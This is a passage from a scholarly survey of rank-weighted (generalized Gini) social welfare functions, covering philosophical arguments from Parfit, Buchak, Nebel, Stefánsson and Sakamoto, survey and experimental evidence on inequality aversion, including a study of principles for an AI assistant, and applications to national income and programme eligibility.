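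Marc Fleurbaey has argued along these lines that a ranking of distributions should be kept separate from the reasons for holding it. Prioritarian functions can also be split into two factors, the mean and an adjustment for inequality. The power mean with $\varepsilon = 2$ gives Q a score of 5.78, which is its mean of 6 less about 4 percent for inequality, and gives R its full mean of 5. If having an equality factor were enough to make a function open to Parfit's objection, prioritarian functions would be open to it too, although their supporters often present immunity to it as a main attraction.

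Larry Temkin accepts the conclusion that others find absurd. He thinks the objection assumes that an outcome cannot be worse in any respect unless it is worse for someone. He argues that it is bad in some respect for the wicked to prosper while the good suffer, even if no change would benefit anyone. A supporter of Gini weights who agrees with Temkin can say that R is better than Q in one respect but worse overall.

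Rank weights do not require the view that inequality is bad in itself. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, rejects that view and defends rank weights under the name relative prioritarianism, on which the interests of the relatively worse off matter more. On her account, a gap between what a party has and what it could have had under another option needs justification, but a gap between parties does not. The third and fourth parties can complain about R and nobody can complain about Q, so R is in no way better than Q.

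### Priority by level or by rank

Parfit's alternative was prioritarianism, which holds that a benefit to someone badly off would matter just as much if that person were alone in the world. Prioritarianism therefore satisfies separability.

Buchak lists three things that Parfit wanted from a theory: a smaller benefit to the worse off should sometimes be better than a larger one to the better off, this should be because the recipients are worse off, and it should not be because inequality is bad. She argues that rank weights meet all three if "worse off" means worse off than others. Prioritarians can reply that a party's rank changes when other parties' fortunes change, so its claim can weaken even if nothing in its own life changes. That looks a lot like caring about the relation between parties. Buchak answers by analogy with risk, where a cautious person can give extra weight to the worst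 case because it is the worst case, without treating safety as a separate good.

Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve defend a view between these two, on which the strength of a party's claim depends on how well off that party is compared with the others the choice affects. An unaffected bystander then has no influence, whereas with rank weights a bystander can reverse the verdict. The drawback, as Buchak notes, is that the value of a distribution then depends on the alternatives to it. There is therefore no single function to maximize.

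### Buchak's argument from risk

Buchak's positive argument starts from a device that John Harsanyi and John Rawls both used. People choose between distributions from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which place in society they will occupy. Her argument has five premises:

1. People behind the veil agree on how good each position would be for the person in it.
2. Each of them assigns an equal probability to being each person.
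3. They rank gambles by risk-weighted expected utility.
4. They have the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable.
5. Their preferences determine which distribution society ought to choose.

She takes the first two from Harsanyi without arguing for them. Together they turn a distribution into a lottery over utilities. Harsanyi then assumed that people maximize expected utility, which leads to the utilitarian rule. Rawls denied that people behind the veil could assign probabilities, and argued that they would use maximin.

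The third premise is Buchak's own theory of rational choice, which she explains with the decision to leave a safe job worth 4 for a start-up. The start-up has a 0.2 probability of leading to a utility of 1, 0.5 of leading to 4, 0.29 of leading to 6 and 0.01 of leading to 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, just above the safe job. The same figure can be built up in layers. The person is sure of at least 1, has a 0.8 chance of at least 3 more, a 0.3 chance of a further 2, and a 0.01 chance of a further 1. Buchak lets the person multiply each layer by a function $r(p)$ of its probability instead of by the probability $p$ itself. With $r(p) = p^2$, the start-up is worth

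$$1 + 0.64\cdot 3 + 0.09\cdot 2 + 0.0001\cdot 1 = 3.1001,$$

and the person keeps the safe job. Buchak considers this rational. Utilities measure how much someone values each outcome and probabilities measure how likely it is, but neither settles how far a better best case makes up for a worse worst case.

If we read the probabilities as shares of a population, the same calculation gives the standard Gini welfare of a society in which 20 percent of people have a utility of 1, 50 percent have 4, and so on. A function $r(p) = p^{\delta}$ likewise corresponds to the single-parameter weights with steepness $\delta$.

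People differ in how much risk they accept, so the fourth premise has to specify one attitude for everyone. Buchak imagines an acquaintance whose shoulder pain is equally likely to come from a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and would slightly ease a pulled muscle. You could reasonably choose either for yourself, but she thinks you should choose ice for someone whose attitude to risk you don't know. Learning that most people would risk the heat wouldn't change that. Tastes are different, because if most people prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla, that is a reason to buy chocolate for a stranger.

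Her explanation is that someone who ends up in a bad position is owed a stronger justification than someone who ends up in a good one. The better off are also owed a justification, so she does not go as far as maximin. They can be asked to give up 20 units so that the worse off gain 10, but perhaps not 2,000 units for the same gain.

She offers two defences of the fifth premise. The veil may remove what distorts moral judgment, such as knowing one's own position and taste for risk. Alternatively, principles about risk and distribution may support each other because both rest on what we can justify to the person who does badly.

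The argument depends mainly on premises 3 and 4. Replacing premise 3 with expected utility gives Harsanyi's utilitarian rule. Replacing premise 4 with the attitude typical of actual people would, on Buchak's reading of the psychological evidence, give extra weight to both the very worst off and the very best off, which no Gini function does. Even if both premises hold, the argument supports weights that fall with rank but does not determine how fast they fall, because Buchak does not say how risk-averse a reasonable person can be. It does not support prioritarian functions, because the weights behind the veil depend on how outcomes rank, not on how good they are.

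An old objection to such arguments is that trading one person's good luck against the same person's bad luck differs from making one person lose so that another can gain. Buchak responds that people may take larger risks than the default on their own behalf, but not on behalf of society. This would also explain why people often accept more risk for themselves than inequality between others.

### Two ways of handling uncertainty

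In the cases so far, each option leads to a known distribution. When the outcome is uncertain, a decision-maker can apply the welfare function in two ways. The ex post method uses the function to score each possible outcome, then takes the expectation of those scores. The ex ante method calculates each party's expected utility, then applies the function to those expected utilities.

Nebel gives a simple case in which the ex post and ex ante methods disagree. The first policy gives Ann and Bob 3 each. The second uses a coin toss to decide which of them gets 8 and which gets 0. With standard Gini weights of 3/4 for the worse off and 1/4 for the better off, the ex post method scores the first policy at 3 and the second at 2. It favors the first, although Ann and Bob each have an expected utility of 4 under the second. The ex ante method scores the second policy at 4 and favors it, although the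 result is certain to be a distribution worth 2, which is worse than the 3 from the first policy.

The two methods disagree in the same way if we replace the Gini weights with a prioritarian function, such as a sum of square roots. The plain sum avoids the conflict because the total of the expected utilities equals the expected total. Harsanyi based a second argument for utilitarianism on this fact.

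The ex ante method can explain why a lottery seems fair, a point usually credited to Peter Diamond. Suppose two patients need the only available kidney, and receiving it is worth 1. Tossing a coin gives each patient an expected utility of 1/2, so the ex ante score is 1/2, while giving the kidney directly to one of them scores 1/4. The ex post method scores both procedures at 1/4. A kidney-exchange programme that measures each patient's utility by the probability of a match is already using the ex ante method.

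Buchak's theory seems to avoid the problem. If Ann and Bob weigh their own risks with $r(p) = p^2$, each values the coin toss at only 2, and both prefer the policy that gives them 3. Nebel shows that this agreement breaks down in other cases. In the table, Cat and Dan weigh their own risks in the same way and face four options that depend on a coin toss.

| Option | Heads: Cat, Dan | Tails: Cat, Dan | Gini welfare on heads, on tails | Value of the gamble to Cat, to Dan | Ex post score | Ex ante score | Veil score |
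|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 32, 32 | 38, 26 | 32 | 29 | 30 |
| L | 32, 28 | 60, 32 | 29, 39 | 39, 29 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 32 |
| M | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 26, 38 | 32, 32 | 29 | 32 | 30 |
| N | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31, 31 | 31, 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |

The ex post score gives a weight of 3/4 to the lower of the two possible welfare figures and 1/4 to the higher. It ranks K above L, although Cat and Dan both prefer L. The ex ante score weights the two personal values in the same way. It ranks M above L, although L leads to a better distribution on both heads and tails. A decision-maker who saw the result of the coin toss first would choose L in either case, so someone who follows the ex ante method would have to refuse to see the result before choosing, even for free.

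Nebel argues that a person behind the veil would use neither method. Not knowing whether they are Cat or Dan, or how the coin will land, they face four equally likely utilities and weight them by 7, 5, 3 and 1 (divided by 16), which gives the last column. This ranks N above K, although K is better however the coin lands, and N above M, although both people prefer M. Pooling the four utilities discards the information about which belong to the same person and which occur together.

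A similar conflict arises in the earlier example with weights of 5, 3 and 1, where option y beats x if the unaffected party C has 0, and x beats y if C has 10. Suppose one gamble leads to y with C at 0 on heads and to x with C at 10 on tails, while a second leads to x with C at 0 on heads and to y with C at 10 on tails. The first gives the better distribution whichever way the coin lands. Yet under both gambles A has an even chance of 4 or 5, B of 6 or 8, and C of 0 or 10, so none of them has a reason to prefer either. If we add a hundredth of a unit to everyone's utility under the second gamble, all three prefer it, even though it still gives the worse distribution whichever way the coin lands. Every function that violates separability allows gambles like the first two. This construction doesn't work against prioritarian functions, but they still face the conflict in Ann and Bob's case.

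Nebel claims only to cast doubt on deriving rank weights from the veil of ignorance, not to refute them. Someone who thinks inequality is bad even when it is bad for nobody can override unanimous preferences without contradicting their own view. This is harder for Buchak, because she wants to justify each policy to each person, and K can't be justified to Cat or Dan when L is available.

### Unknown odds

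Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, uses Buchak's fourth premise to argue against her conclusion. Suppose you can win $10 if a coin lands heads. You know that one coin is fair. Another has either two heads or two tails, and you have no idea which. You may think heads is equally likely with either coin, but many people would pay more to bet on the fair one. Stefánsson argues that this preference, called ambiguity aversion, is a form of risk aversion, because the second bet has the same expected chance of winning but a wider spread of possible chances. If ambiguity aversion is also reasonable, people with the most risk-averse reasonable attitude must have it.

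Buchak's decision theory does not allow for ambiguity aversion. Stefánsson instead uses a theory that leads to a different kind of egalitarian rule, under which the value of a person's position depends on the whole distribution. In his example, two positions have utilities of 9 and 4 on their own. In a society with half its people in each, the positions contribute values of 3 and 2, each weighted by one half. The argument is also a reason not to derive a prioritarian or utilitarian function from the veil of ignorance, unless people behind it are indifferent to ambiguity.

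A reply can be drawn from Buchak's paper. She assigns equal probabilities to express equal concern for everyone, not as an estimate that someone behind the veil might doubt. If the probabilities are stipulated, there is no ambiguity to be averse to. Stefánsson acknowledges this reply, but he suggests that an argument whose results differ so much after small changes to its set-up may be unable to settle the dispute between theories of distribution.

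### Small inequalities and large ones

Nebel and Stefánsson (2022) raise an objection that involves neither a veil of ignorance nor uncertainty. In *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, they show that moderate-looking judgments about small inequalities can imply extreme judgments about large ones. They adapt the economist Matthew Rabin's 2000 result that an expected-utility maximizer who turns down small bets must also turn down absurdly favourable large ones.

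The argument begins with prioritarian functions, which apply a concave curve $f$ to each person's utility. Suppose that, at every level $w$, you would rather have two people at $w$ than one at $w-0.5$ and the other at $w+1$. Then a gain from 101 to 102 must be worth less than a gain from 100.5 to 101, which by concavity is worth at most half of a gain from 100 to 101. In the same way, each unit is worth less than half of the one before, so all the units above 100 together are worth less than the unit from 99 to 100. A loss of one unit from 100 therefore outweighs any gain to another person at 100, however large.

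Limiting the initial judgment to levels up to 100 does not help much. If the small loss is 0.75 instead of 0.5, a prioritarian must still prefer everyone at 75 to half the population at 55 and the other half at 1.67 million. For functions that depend only on ratios, such as the power means, a single judgment is enough to produce this kind of result. Anyone who once refuses to let one person lose 0.5 percent so that an equally well-off person can gain 1 percent must hold that no gain makes up for a loss of 2 percent. The power mean with $\varepsilon = 2$ avoids this result because the first trade raises its value.

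Rank weights avoid this problem. For two people, the same small-stakes preference implies only that the worse-off person has more than twice the weight of the better-off one. Offsetting a loss of 10 to the worse-off person could therefore require a gain of somewhat above 20 to the better-off person, but never an unlimited gain. Nebel and Stefánsson construct a separate dilemma for generalized Gini functions.

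Suppose that, in a population of 10,000, you would rather have any two people at neighbouring ranks both at some welfare level $w$ than one at $w-0.9$ and the other at $w+1$, as long as nobody's rank changes. The better-off rank must then have less than nine-tenths of the weight of the worse-off rank. If this holds for every neighbouring pair, the top half's total weight is less than $0.9^{5000}$ times the bottom half's. It is then better for everyone to be at $w$ than for half to be at $w-2$ and half at $w + 1.23\times10^{229}$. Even if the judgment applies only within the worst-off tenth, a loss of 2 for each person in that tenth outweighs a gain of about $10^{43}$ for each of the others.

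Someone might accept this because such a vast gain creates vast inequality. Nebel and Stefánsson reply that under Gini functions, the same gain is always an improvement if nobody loses, however much inequality it creates. It would be odd for a loss of 2 units to turn an enormous improvement into a disaster.

The standard Gini weights avoid the extreme result because they violate the initial judgment almost everywhere. The tenth and eleventh best-off people have weights of 19 and 21, a ratio just above nine-tenths, and the ratio approaches one further down the ranking. With 10,000 people, the two worst-off have weights of 19,999 and 19,997, so the function is almost utilitarian in a trade between them. But the ratio for the two best-off people is only one-third. Nebel and Stefánsson find it strange to be most concerned about inequality between people in adjacent ranks at the top.

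Neighbouring ranks are hard to judge by intuition, though, because people who consider a pair in isolation probably do not imagine thousands of others ranked above and below. Under the standard weights, the bottom half always counts three times as much as the top half, so a gain of 6 for each party in the top half makes up for a loss of 2 for each party in the bottom half. The dilemma also depends on the number of parties. With four parties and weights that fall by a tenth at each rank, a gain of about 2.5 for each of the upper two makes up for a loss of 2 for each of the lower two. The dilemma is therefore weak evidence against using rank weights for a handful of groups.

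### Many small gains against one large loss

T. M. Scanlon imagined a man called Jones trapped in the transmitter room of a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching. It seems just as clear that a community should not make everyone's life much worse to spare one person a minor inconvenience.

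Sakamoto (2023), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, states these two convictions as axioms. The non-aggregation axiom allows imposing small losses on any number of rich people to give one poor person a large gain. The quantitative aggregation axiom allows imposing a small loss on one person to give larger gains to some fixed number of others. Sakamoto proves that no transitive ranking can satisfy both axioms and also count a change that harms everyone as worse, which extends an earlier impossibility result by Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden.

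To follow his proof with numbers, suppose that a gain of 10 to one poor person justifies a loss of 1 to each of any number of rich people, and that a gain of 10 to each of five people justifies a loss of 1 to one person. Let 11 poor people have 10 each and 605 rich people have 100 each.

- Help the poor one at a time, taking 1 from every rich person each time. After eleven steps the poor have 20 and the rich have 89.
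- Now take 1 from a poor person and give 10 to each of five rich people. Do this eleven times for each poor person, choosing new rich people every time. These 121 steps reach all 605 rich people once.

The poor end with 9 and the rich with 99. Each step was allowed, yet everyone has lost 1.

This problem affects every welfare function, including prioritarian ones, and no family of functions has every desirable property. With standard Gini weights, a gain of 10 to the worst-off party outweighs a loss of 1 to everyone else only if there are at most 21 parties. With more parties, the worst-off party's weight is too small relative to the others' combined weight, so a large enough audience for the match would outweigh Jones.

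Geometric weights, which fall by the same proportion at each rank, can protect the worst off in a population of any size, but only by giving negligible weight to almost everyone else. Sakamoto considers a million people, takes the square root of each person's utility, and applies weights that fall by about 1 percent per rank. Having everyone at 100 then counts as better than having one person at 90, 999 people at 100, and the remaining 999,000 at 300. The result is the same without the square root, so it is due to the weights.

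He proposes a weaker aggregation axiom, under which the gains must go to a sufficiently large proportion of the population. This can be combined with non-aggregation, but under the standard axioms only by dropping the requirement that duplicating every party leaves the verdict unchanged. His example of a suitable rule is

$$V(u) = \lambda \sum_{i:\,u_i<\theta} (u_i - \theta) + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i,$$

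where $\theta$ is a poverty line and $\lambda$ may depend on the size of the population. Shortfalls below the line are added up and not averaged, so one person's misery does not fade as the population grows. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and a very large population, a gain of 10 to a person who stays below the line adds 2 to the score, while a loss of 1 to everyone else takes away only 0.8. In the other direction, a loss of 1 to the poor person costs 0.2, which a gain of 10 to 3 percent of the population more than repays.

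The rule gives priority by level, not by rank, although Sakamoto notes that a rank-weighted sum could replace the average in the second term. He also points out that tormenting one person to double everyone else's utility can count as an improvement under the rule, as in Ursula Le Guin's story of Omelas, a happy city that depends on the misery of one child. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and the poverty line at 0, one person at −100 and everyone else at 200 scores about 140, while one person at 0 and everyone else at 100 scores about 80. Capping how much the utility of the well-off can count would prevent this, but large gains above a certain level would then be worth almost nothing.

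## What people choose in surveys and experiments

The arguments in the previous section rely on a few philosophers' judgments about imagined cases. Economists and psychologists have put similar cases to students and members of the public, usually by describing two or three policies and asking which is best. The answers can show whether people accept the axioms behind rank weights and roughly how much priority they give to the worse off, though they can't settle which welfare function is right.

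### Transfers from richer to poorer people

Amiel and Cowell (1992), in *Measurement of Income Inequality*, tested the Pigou-Dalton axiom by asking students to compare lists of incomes and to judge verbal statements of the axiom. Many students did not accept it, though many economists had treated it as obvious. According to *Does the Gini index represent* (2024), approval is especially low for transfers that involve neither the richest nor the poorest person, and many later experiments have confirmed this.

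Some of this reluctance is consistent with rank weights. If five people have weights of 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1, a transfer from the fourth to the second leaves welfare unchanged, so a respondent could reasonably be indifferent to it. But anyone who thinks such a transfer makes matters worse disagrees with every generalized Gini function and every prioritarian function.

However, the questionnaires asked which list was more unequal, and a person can favour a transfer without thinking it reduces inequality. The respondents were also students, including those at 17 American universities whom Amiel, Cowell and Slottje surveyed for *Why Do People Violate the Transfer Principle* (2004). *Measurement of income inequality re-examined* (2016) also reports puzzling and inconsistent answers in Amiel and Cowell's results.

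The resistance to transfers in the middle of the distribution did not appear in an experiment that asked people to choose between policies. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Van Ourti (2012), in *An experimental test of the concentration index*, had 84 students in Rotterdam choose policies for an imaginary country with five equally large groups. In four of the questions, every group had the same income and only life expectancy varied. Between 71 and 88 percent chose the policy with the narrower spread. In one of these questions, the policies differed only in the middle of the distribution. Two groups would live to 76 and 80 under one policy, and to 74 and 82 under the other. About 88 percent chose 76 and 80.

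### When income and health both vary

Bleichrodt and colleagues mainly tested the concentration index, which ranks people by income but adds up their health. It assumes that moving health from a richer to a poorer person is always an improvement, as long as the order of incomes stays the same. In twelve tests of this assumption, only 13 to 30 percent of the students made choices consistent with it.

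One test gave the five groups monthly incomes of €470, €750, €1,010, €1,340 and €2,180. Under one policy their life expectancies were 69, 73, 76, 80 and 84. The other policy swapped the figures for the second and third groups, so that the poorer of the two lived to 76 and the richer to 73. Only 18 percent chose the swap.

A Gini function of health alone ranks the two policies equally, because both produce the same five life expectancies. The result is a bigger problem for functions of overall well-being. If a group's well-being is the sum of an income part and a health part, the swap leaves the total unchanged and narrows the gap between the two groups. Gini and prioritarian functions should therefore both rank the swap higher, but 82 percent of the students did not favour it.

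The students may have thought that income and health don't simply add up. Bleichrodt and colleagues cite evidence that people get more out of extra income when they are healthier, in which case giving longer lives to richer people could raise total well-being. The swap also reduces lifetime income by €9,360 per person affected, because three years of life move to people who earn less, but the researchers found no sign that students had taken this loss into account. In a questionnaire by the economist Tarroux, however, most respondents were more averse to a correlation between advantages than to a wide spread in each. Rank weights can be applied only after settling how people combine income and health into one utility.

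### Estimates of steepness

*Parameterizing standard measures of income and health inequality using choice experiments* (Hardardottir, Gerdtham and Wengström, 2021) estimated $\delta$, the steepness of the single-parameter weights, from an internet survey of a representative Swedish sample. For health ranked by income, the median respondent's preferences matched the concentration index, which uses $\delta = 2$ like the standard Gini weights. For income, the median respondent gave the poor more weight than the Gini index does. Women and people in poorer health gave the poor more weight than men and healthier people did.

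A median near 2 can conceal wide disagreement among respondents. O'Donnell, Robson and Van Ourti (2021), in *Aversion to Health Inequality, Correlation and Causation*, describe a 2020 study by Hurley, Mentzakis and Walli-Attaei whose average estimates were also in line with the Gini and concentration indices. The respondents fell into two groups, one very strongly averse to inequality and the other ranging from mildly averse to favouring it. Neither group held the moderate view that the average suggests, so a planner who adopted the average weights would impose a compromise that few respondents had chosen.

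The largest recent estimate comes from *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands* (Robson, Harlass and Brück, 2026), which surveyed 1,101 adults in June 2025. Respondents answered seven questions, each a choice between two programmes. Programme A would give a healthier group 81 years of healthy life and a less healthy group 65. Programme B would give the healthier group 77 years, while the less healthy group's years fell from 70 in the first question to 64 in the last. The point where a person switches from B to A shows how much total health they would give up for a more equal distribution.

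Most people (89 percent) would give up some total health to reduce inequality. The median respondent switched when option B offered the less healthy group about 66.5 years, accepting a loss of 4 years for the healthier group in return for a gain of 1.5 years for the less healthy one. When the researchers labelled the groups as the richest and poorest fifths, 52 percent of respondents gave no extra weight to either, 31 percent favoured the poor and 18 percent favoured the rich.

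Two of the seven questions also test levelling down. In the sixth, choosing B takes 4 years from the healthier group and leaves the less healthy group at 65 years. In the seventh, B is worse for both groups. Robson and colleagues classify people who choose B in these questions as egalitarians, and no function that satisfies strong Pareto can represent their choices.

The main results come from 472 of the 1,101 respondents. The researchers excluded the others for failing comprehension checks, answering in under five minutes, or giving answers that fitted no category. They found fewer extreme patterns among the better-quality answers, which suggests that some apparent egalitarianism in such surveys comes from confusion.

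### One answer, three functions

In the median Dutch answer, (81, 65) and (77, 66.5) are equally good. Robson and colleagues represent this answer by a power mean with $\varepsilon = 5.36$. An exponential function with $a$ of about 0.074 fits it just as well, as does a rank-weighted sum with weights of 8/11 for the worse-off group and 3/11 for the better-off one. With those weights, the worse-off group's gain of 1.5 exactly offsets the better-off group's loss of 4, since $8 \cdot 1.5 = 3 \cdot 4$. The weights correspond to a $\delta$ of about 1.87 and are close to the standard Gini weights.

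The three functions give different results once the gap between the groups changes. The table shows how many years the better-off group must gain, for small changes, to offset each year the worse-off group loses.

| Function fitted to the median answer | Groups at 70 and 71 | Groups at 62 and 74 | Groups at 40 and 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power mean | 1.08 | 2.6 | 41 |
| Exponential | 1.08 | 2.4 | 19.5 |
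| Rank-weighted | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Surveys usually describe realistic gaps, for which the functions give nearly the same results. Very large or very small gaps would make the functions easier to distinguish, but few people have practice judging a society in which half the population dies at 40. When the groups are nearly equal, a respondent who splits things evenly out of habit gives the same answer as one who weights by rank.

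Adding a third person doesn't necessarily help distinguish a Gini function from maximin. O'Donnell and colleagues had 32 students divide a budget among three people whose health benefited from it at different rates. Their estimates of $\varepsilon$ lay between 0.5 and 1.3, far below the Dutch figure, and most of the students appeared to follow maximin. But someone following a Gini function can make the same choices in this kind of task. Suppose that a unit of resources gives one person 1 unit of health and another person 2. Starting from equal health, moving a unit of resources from the first person to the second lowers the first's health by 1 and raises the second's by 2. The standard Gini weights are 3 for the worse-off person and 1 for the better-off, so the loss counts for 3 and the gain for 2. Someone using these weights therefore keeps health equal, as maximin requires.

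In an appendix, O'Donnell and colleagues compared constant weights with weights based on health rank, and found that the students' choices looked more consistent with constant weights. They present this result as only suggestive. Participants controlled the health of all three people, so the experiment didn't include anyone whose health stayed fixed. It was also a small pilot for a study that Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti published in 2024 as *Aversion to Health Inequality*.

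### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) used a game with real payments to study choices behind the veil of ignorance, with 2,508 participants in the United Kingdom across five studies. Each participant joined a group of four players who harvested trees from fields, some richer than others, and chose a principle for an AI assistant. Under one principle, the assistant would collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players in rich fields. Under the other, it would collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, and others did not.

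In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 9.3 times as high behind the veil. In the two largest studies, with about 890 people each, they were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. The effect also appeared when participants knew that the other players were bots. It was not statistically significant in the fifth study, which replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B".

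The researchers then gave people a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some participants who had chosen to help the disadvantaged now stood to gain from the other principle. Among them, 66 percent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their position.

The first study bears on Buchak's argument, which derives priority for the worse off from a cautious attitude to risk. Participants' attitudes to risk explained only 6.5 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness explained 51 percent. However, participants gave their reasons after choosing, so their mentions of fairness may partly describe their choices rather than what caused them. Buchak's claim is also about the attitude to risk people ought to adopt when choosing for others, which a questionnaire about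 their own risk-taking does not measure.

The experiment offered only two principles. Weidinger and colleagues call the one that helps the disadvantaged "prioritarian", but it is closer to maximin than to the prioritarian functions discussed here. A Gini function could favour either choice. With four players and the standard weights, it favours helping the best-off player over the worst-off one only if the assistant can collect more than seven times as many trees for the best-off player, assuming the players' order stays the same. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing hybrid principles that guarantee something to the worst off and otherwise maximize the total, which they note found support in earlier laboratory studies.

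### Compromises between groups

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared the sum with the Nash product. They asked American adults to pick the "best compromise" among three health-policy proposals, each affecting three equally large groups. In one scenario the proposals cut the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

- $51 for the first group and $1 for each of the others
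- $1 for the first group and $101 for each of the others
- $51 for every group

The middle proposal has the highest sum, 203, and the last has the highest Nash product. The study had four conditions with 102 people in each, which differed in the charts shown. In scenarios where the two rules disagreed, the Nash product's choice received between 116 and 165 of the 216 answers per condition, and the sum's choice received between 24 and 38. Support for the Nash product's choice was lowest in the condition without charts.

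Moore and colleagues also tested an "Inequality Sum", which subtracts a penalty for the gaps between groups. With three equal groups, this is a rank-weighted sum whose weights fall in equal steps, such as 5, 3 and 1. Wherever the two rules differed, participants preferred the Nash product's choice, whatever the size of the penalty. At first sight this looks like evidence against Gini weights.

The main set of scenarios cannot distinguish the Nash product from the Inequality Sum with moderately steep weights. Every benefit was 1, 51 or 101, which leaves only ten possible distributions once the groups are sorted. Weights of 5, 3 and 1 put those ten in the same order as the Nash product does. So do all equal-step weights in which the best-off group's weight is positive but less than half the middle group's. With flatter weights, the Inequality Sum ranks (1, 101, 101) above (51, 51, 51), as the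 plain sum does. With steeper ones, the best-off group's weight reaches zero or turns negative, so levelling down no longer lowers the score. Participants rejected these flatter and steeper versions. Moore and colleagues found two sizes of penalty at which the rules always agreed, and they recommend more tests in that range.

The word "compromise" may also have led people to favour a proposal that no group would resent. The Nash product is itself a prioritarian function, because maximising it is equivalent to maximising the sum of the logarithms of the groups' utilities. The result therefore doesn't show whether people were responding to how little a group got or to its rank among the groups.

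### Moving the bystander

The two kinds of function differ most clearly in how they treat unaffected parties. Suppose that A is worse off than B, and that a policy would help A at B's expense but leave C's utility unchanged. An experimenter can find the largest loss to B that a respondent will accept for each unit that A gains, then repeat the question with C at a different utility level. The answer depends on C's rank only under rank weights, as the table shows for gains and losses too small to alter anyone's rank.

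| Weights, from worst off to best off | C below A and B | C between A and B | C above A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 (standard Gini) | 3 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 4, 2, 1 (halving at each rank) | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4, 1, 1 (half lowest utility, half mean) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Any prioritarian function | same | same | same |

A survey needs to include a case with C in the middle. A respondent who halves the weight at each rank gives the same answer whether C is at the bottom or the top, so researchers who used only those two positions would mistake that person for a prioritarian.

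None of the experiments described here moved a bystander in this way. The nearest evidence is Amiel and Cowell's finding that some students did not accept decomposability, the counterpart of separability for measures of inequality. Decomposability requires that adding the same people to two comparable groups does not change which group is more unequal. However, the students were judging inequality rather than choosing a policy.

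An experimenter would have to keep respondents from ignoring C. Bleichrodt and colleagues faced this problem when they tested whether people judge income and health separately. Respondents who notice that a row of figures is the same under both policies may ignore it to save effort, and will then appear to satisfy separability whatever they value. The researchers varied the order of presentation to make the repeated figures harder to spot. People also make mistakes, with error rates of up to 30 percent in some choice experiments, so a few reversals would be weak evidence. The results would support rank weights only if people accepted larger losses to B when C ranked between A and B than when C ranked below or above both, and did so more often than the reverse.

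## Rank weights in the evaluation of public policy

Survey answers can suggest how steep the weights should be, but whether their steepness changes a decision depends on the data. Economists have applied rank weights to national income, job training, health and taxation.

### National income adjusted for inequality

Mean income is a common way to compare countries, but it doesn't reflect how income is distributed. Sen (1976), in *Real National Income*, proposed multiplying mean income by one minus the Gini coefficient, which gives the standard Gini welfare of incomes. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* calls the result the Sen mean.

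Suppose country A has a mean income of $50,000 and a Gini coefficient of 0.39, while country B has a mean of $45,000 and a coefficient of 0.28. A ranks first by mean income, but B ranks first by Gini welfare, with $32,400 to A's $30,500. With these coefficients, A would rank first by Gini welfare only if its mean were at least 18 percent higher than B's.

The same calculation works for one country over time. If mean income grows by 2 percent while the Gini coefficient rises from 0.30 to 0.32, Gini welfare falls by about 0.9 percent. Because every weight is positive, welfare can fall only if income has fallen at some rank.

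Comparisons using real data need a mean and a Gini coefficient for the same kind of income. Multiplying GDP per head by a coefficient for household income mixes two different quantities. The available figures may also be for different years. In June 2026, the OECD's *Income and wealth distribution database*, an official source of Gini coefficients for mostly rich countries, added 2024 figures for Finland and Sweden but 2023 figures for Germany and Norway.

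### Choosing who gets a programme

Governments also have to decide who is eligible for a programme. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), in *Equality-Minded Treatment Choice*, developed a way to make this decision using a randomized experiment. The data must show each participant's characteristics, whether they were offered the programme, and how they fared afterwards. An eligibility rule might offer training to everyone with less than twelve years of education.

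Nobody can observe what the same person would earn both with and without the programme. The method gets around this in four steps:

1. Take a possible rule and keep the participants whose treatment in the experiment matches what the rule would have given them.
2. Weight each of them by the inverse of the probability of that treatment. If the experiment offered the programme to two-thirds of participants, someone who got the offer counts as 1.5 people and someone who did not counts as 3. The result is an estimate of how earnings would be distributed if the rule applied to everyone.
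3. Calculate the rank-weighted welfare of that distribution.
4. Repeat this for every rule under consideration and choose the one with the highest welfare.

With the single-parameter weights, welfare in the third step is

$$W_\delta(G) = \int_0^\infty \big(1 - F_G(y)\big)^{\delta}\, dy,$$

where $G$ is the group that the rule makes eligible and $F_G(y)$ is the share of people who would earn $y$ or less. When $\delta$ is a whole number, the expression inside the integral is the probability that $\delta$ people drawn at random all earn more than $y$. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected earnings of the poorest person drawn, as in the earlier interpretation of the Gini weights.

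An analyst who wants to maximize mean earnings can consider each type of person separately and offer the programme wherever the average gain is positive. With rank weights, however, welfare is not separable, so whether to offer the programme to one group can depend on whether another group gets it. The analyst therefore has to compare complete rules for who gets the programme.

The analyst also needs to know more than each group's average gain. Kitagawa and Tetenov compare log-normal distributions, a skewed shape often used for incomes, all with a median of 1. As the spread parameter rises from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1, the mean rises from 1.03 to 1.13 to 1.65, but Gini welfare falls from 0.89 to 0.82 to 0.79. Gini welfare rises again once the parameter passes 0.87, because the gains at the top then outweigh the losses lower down.

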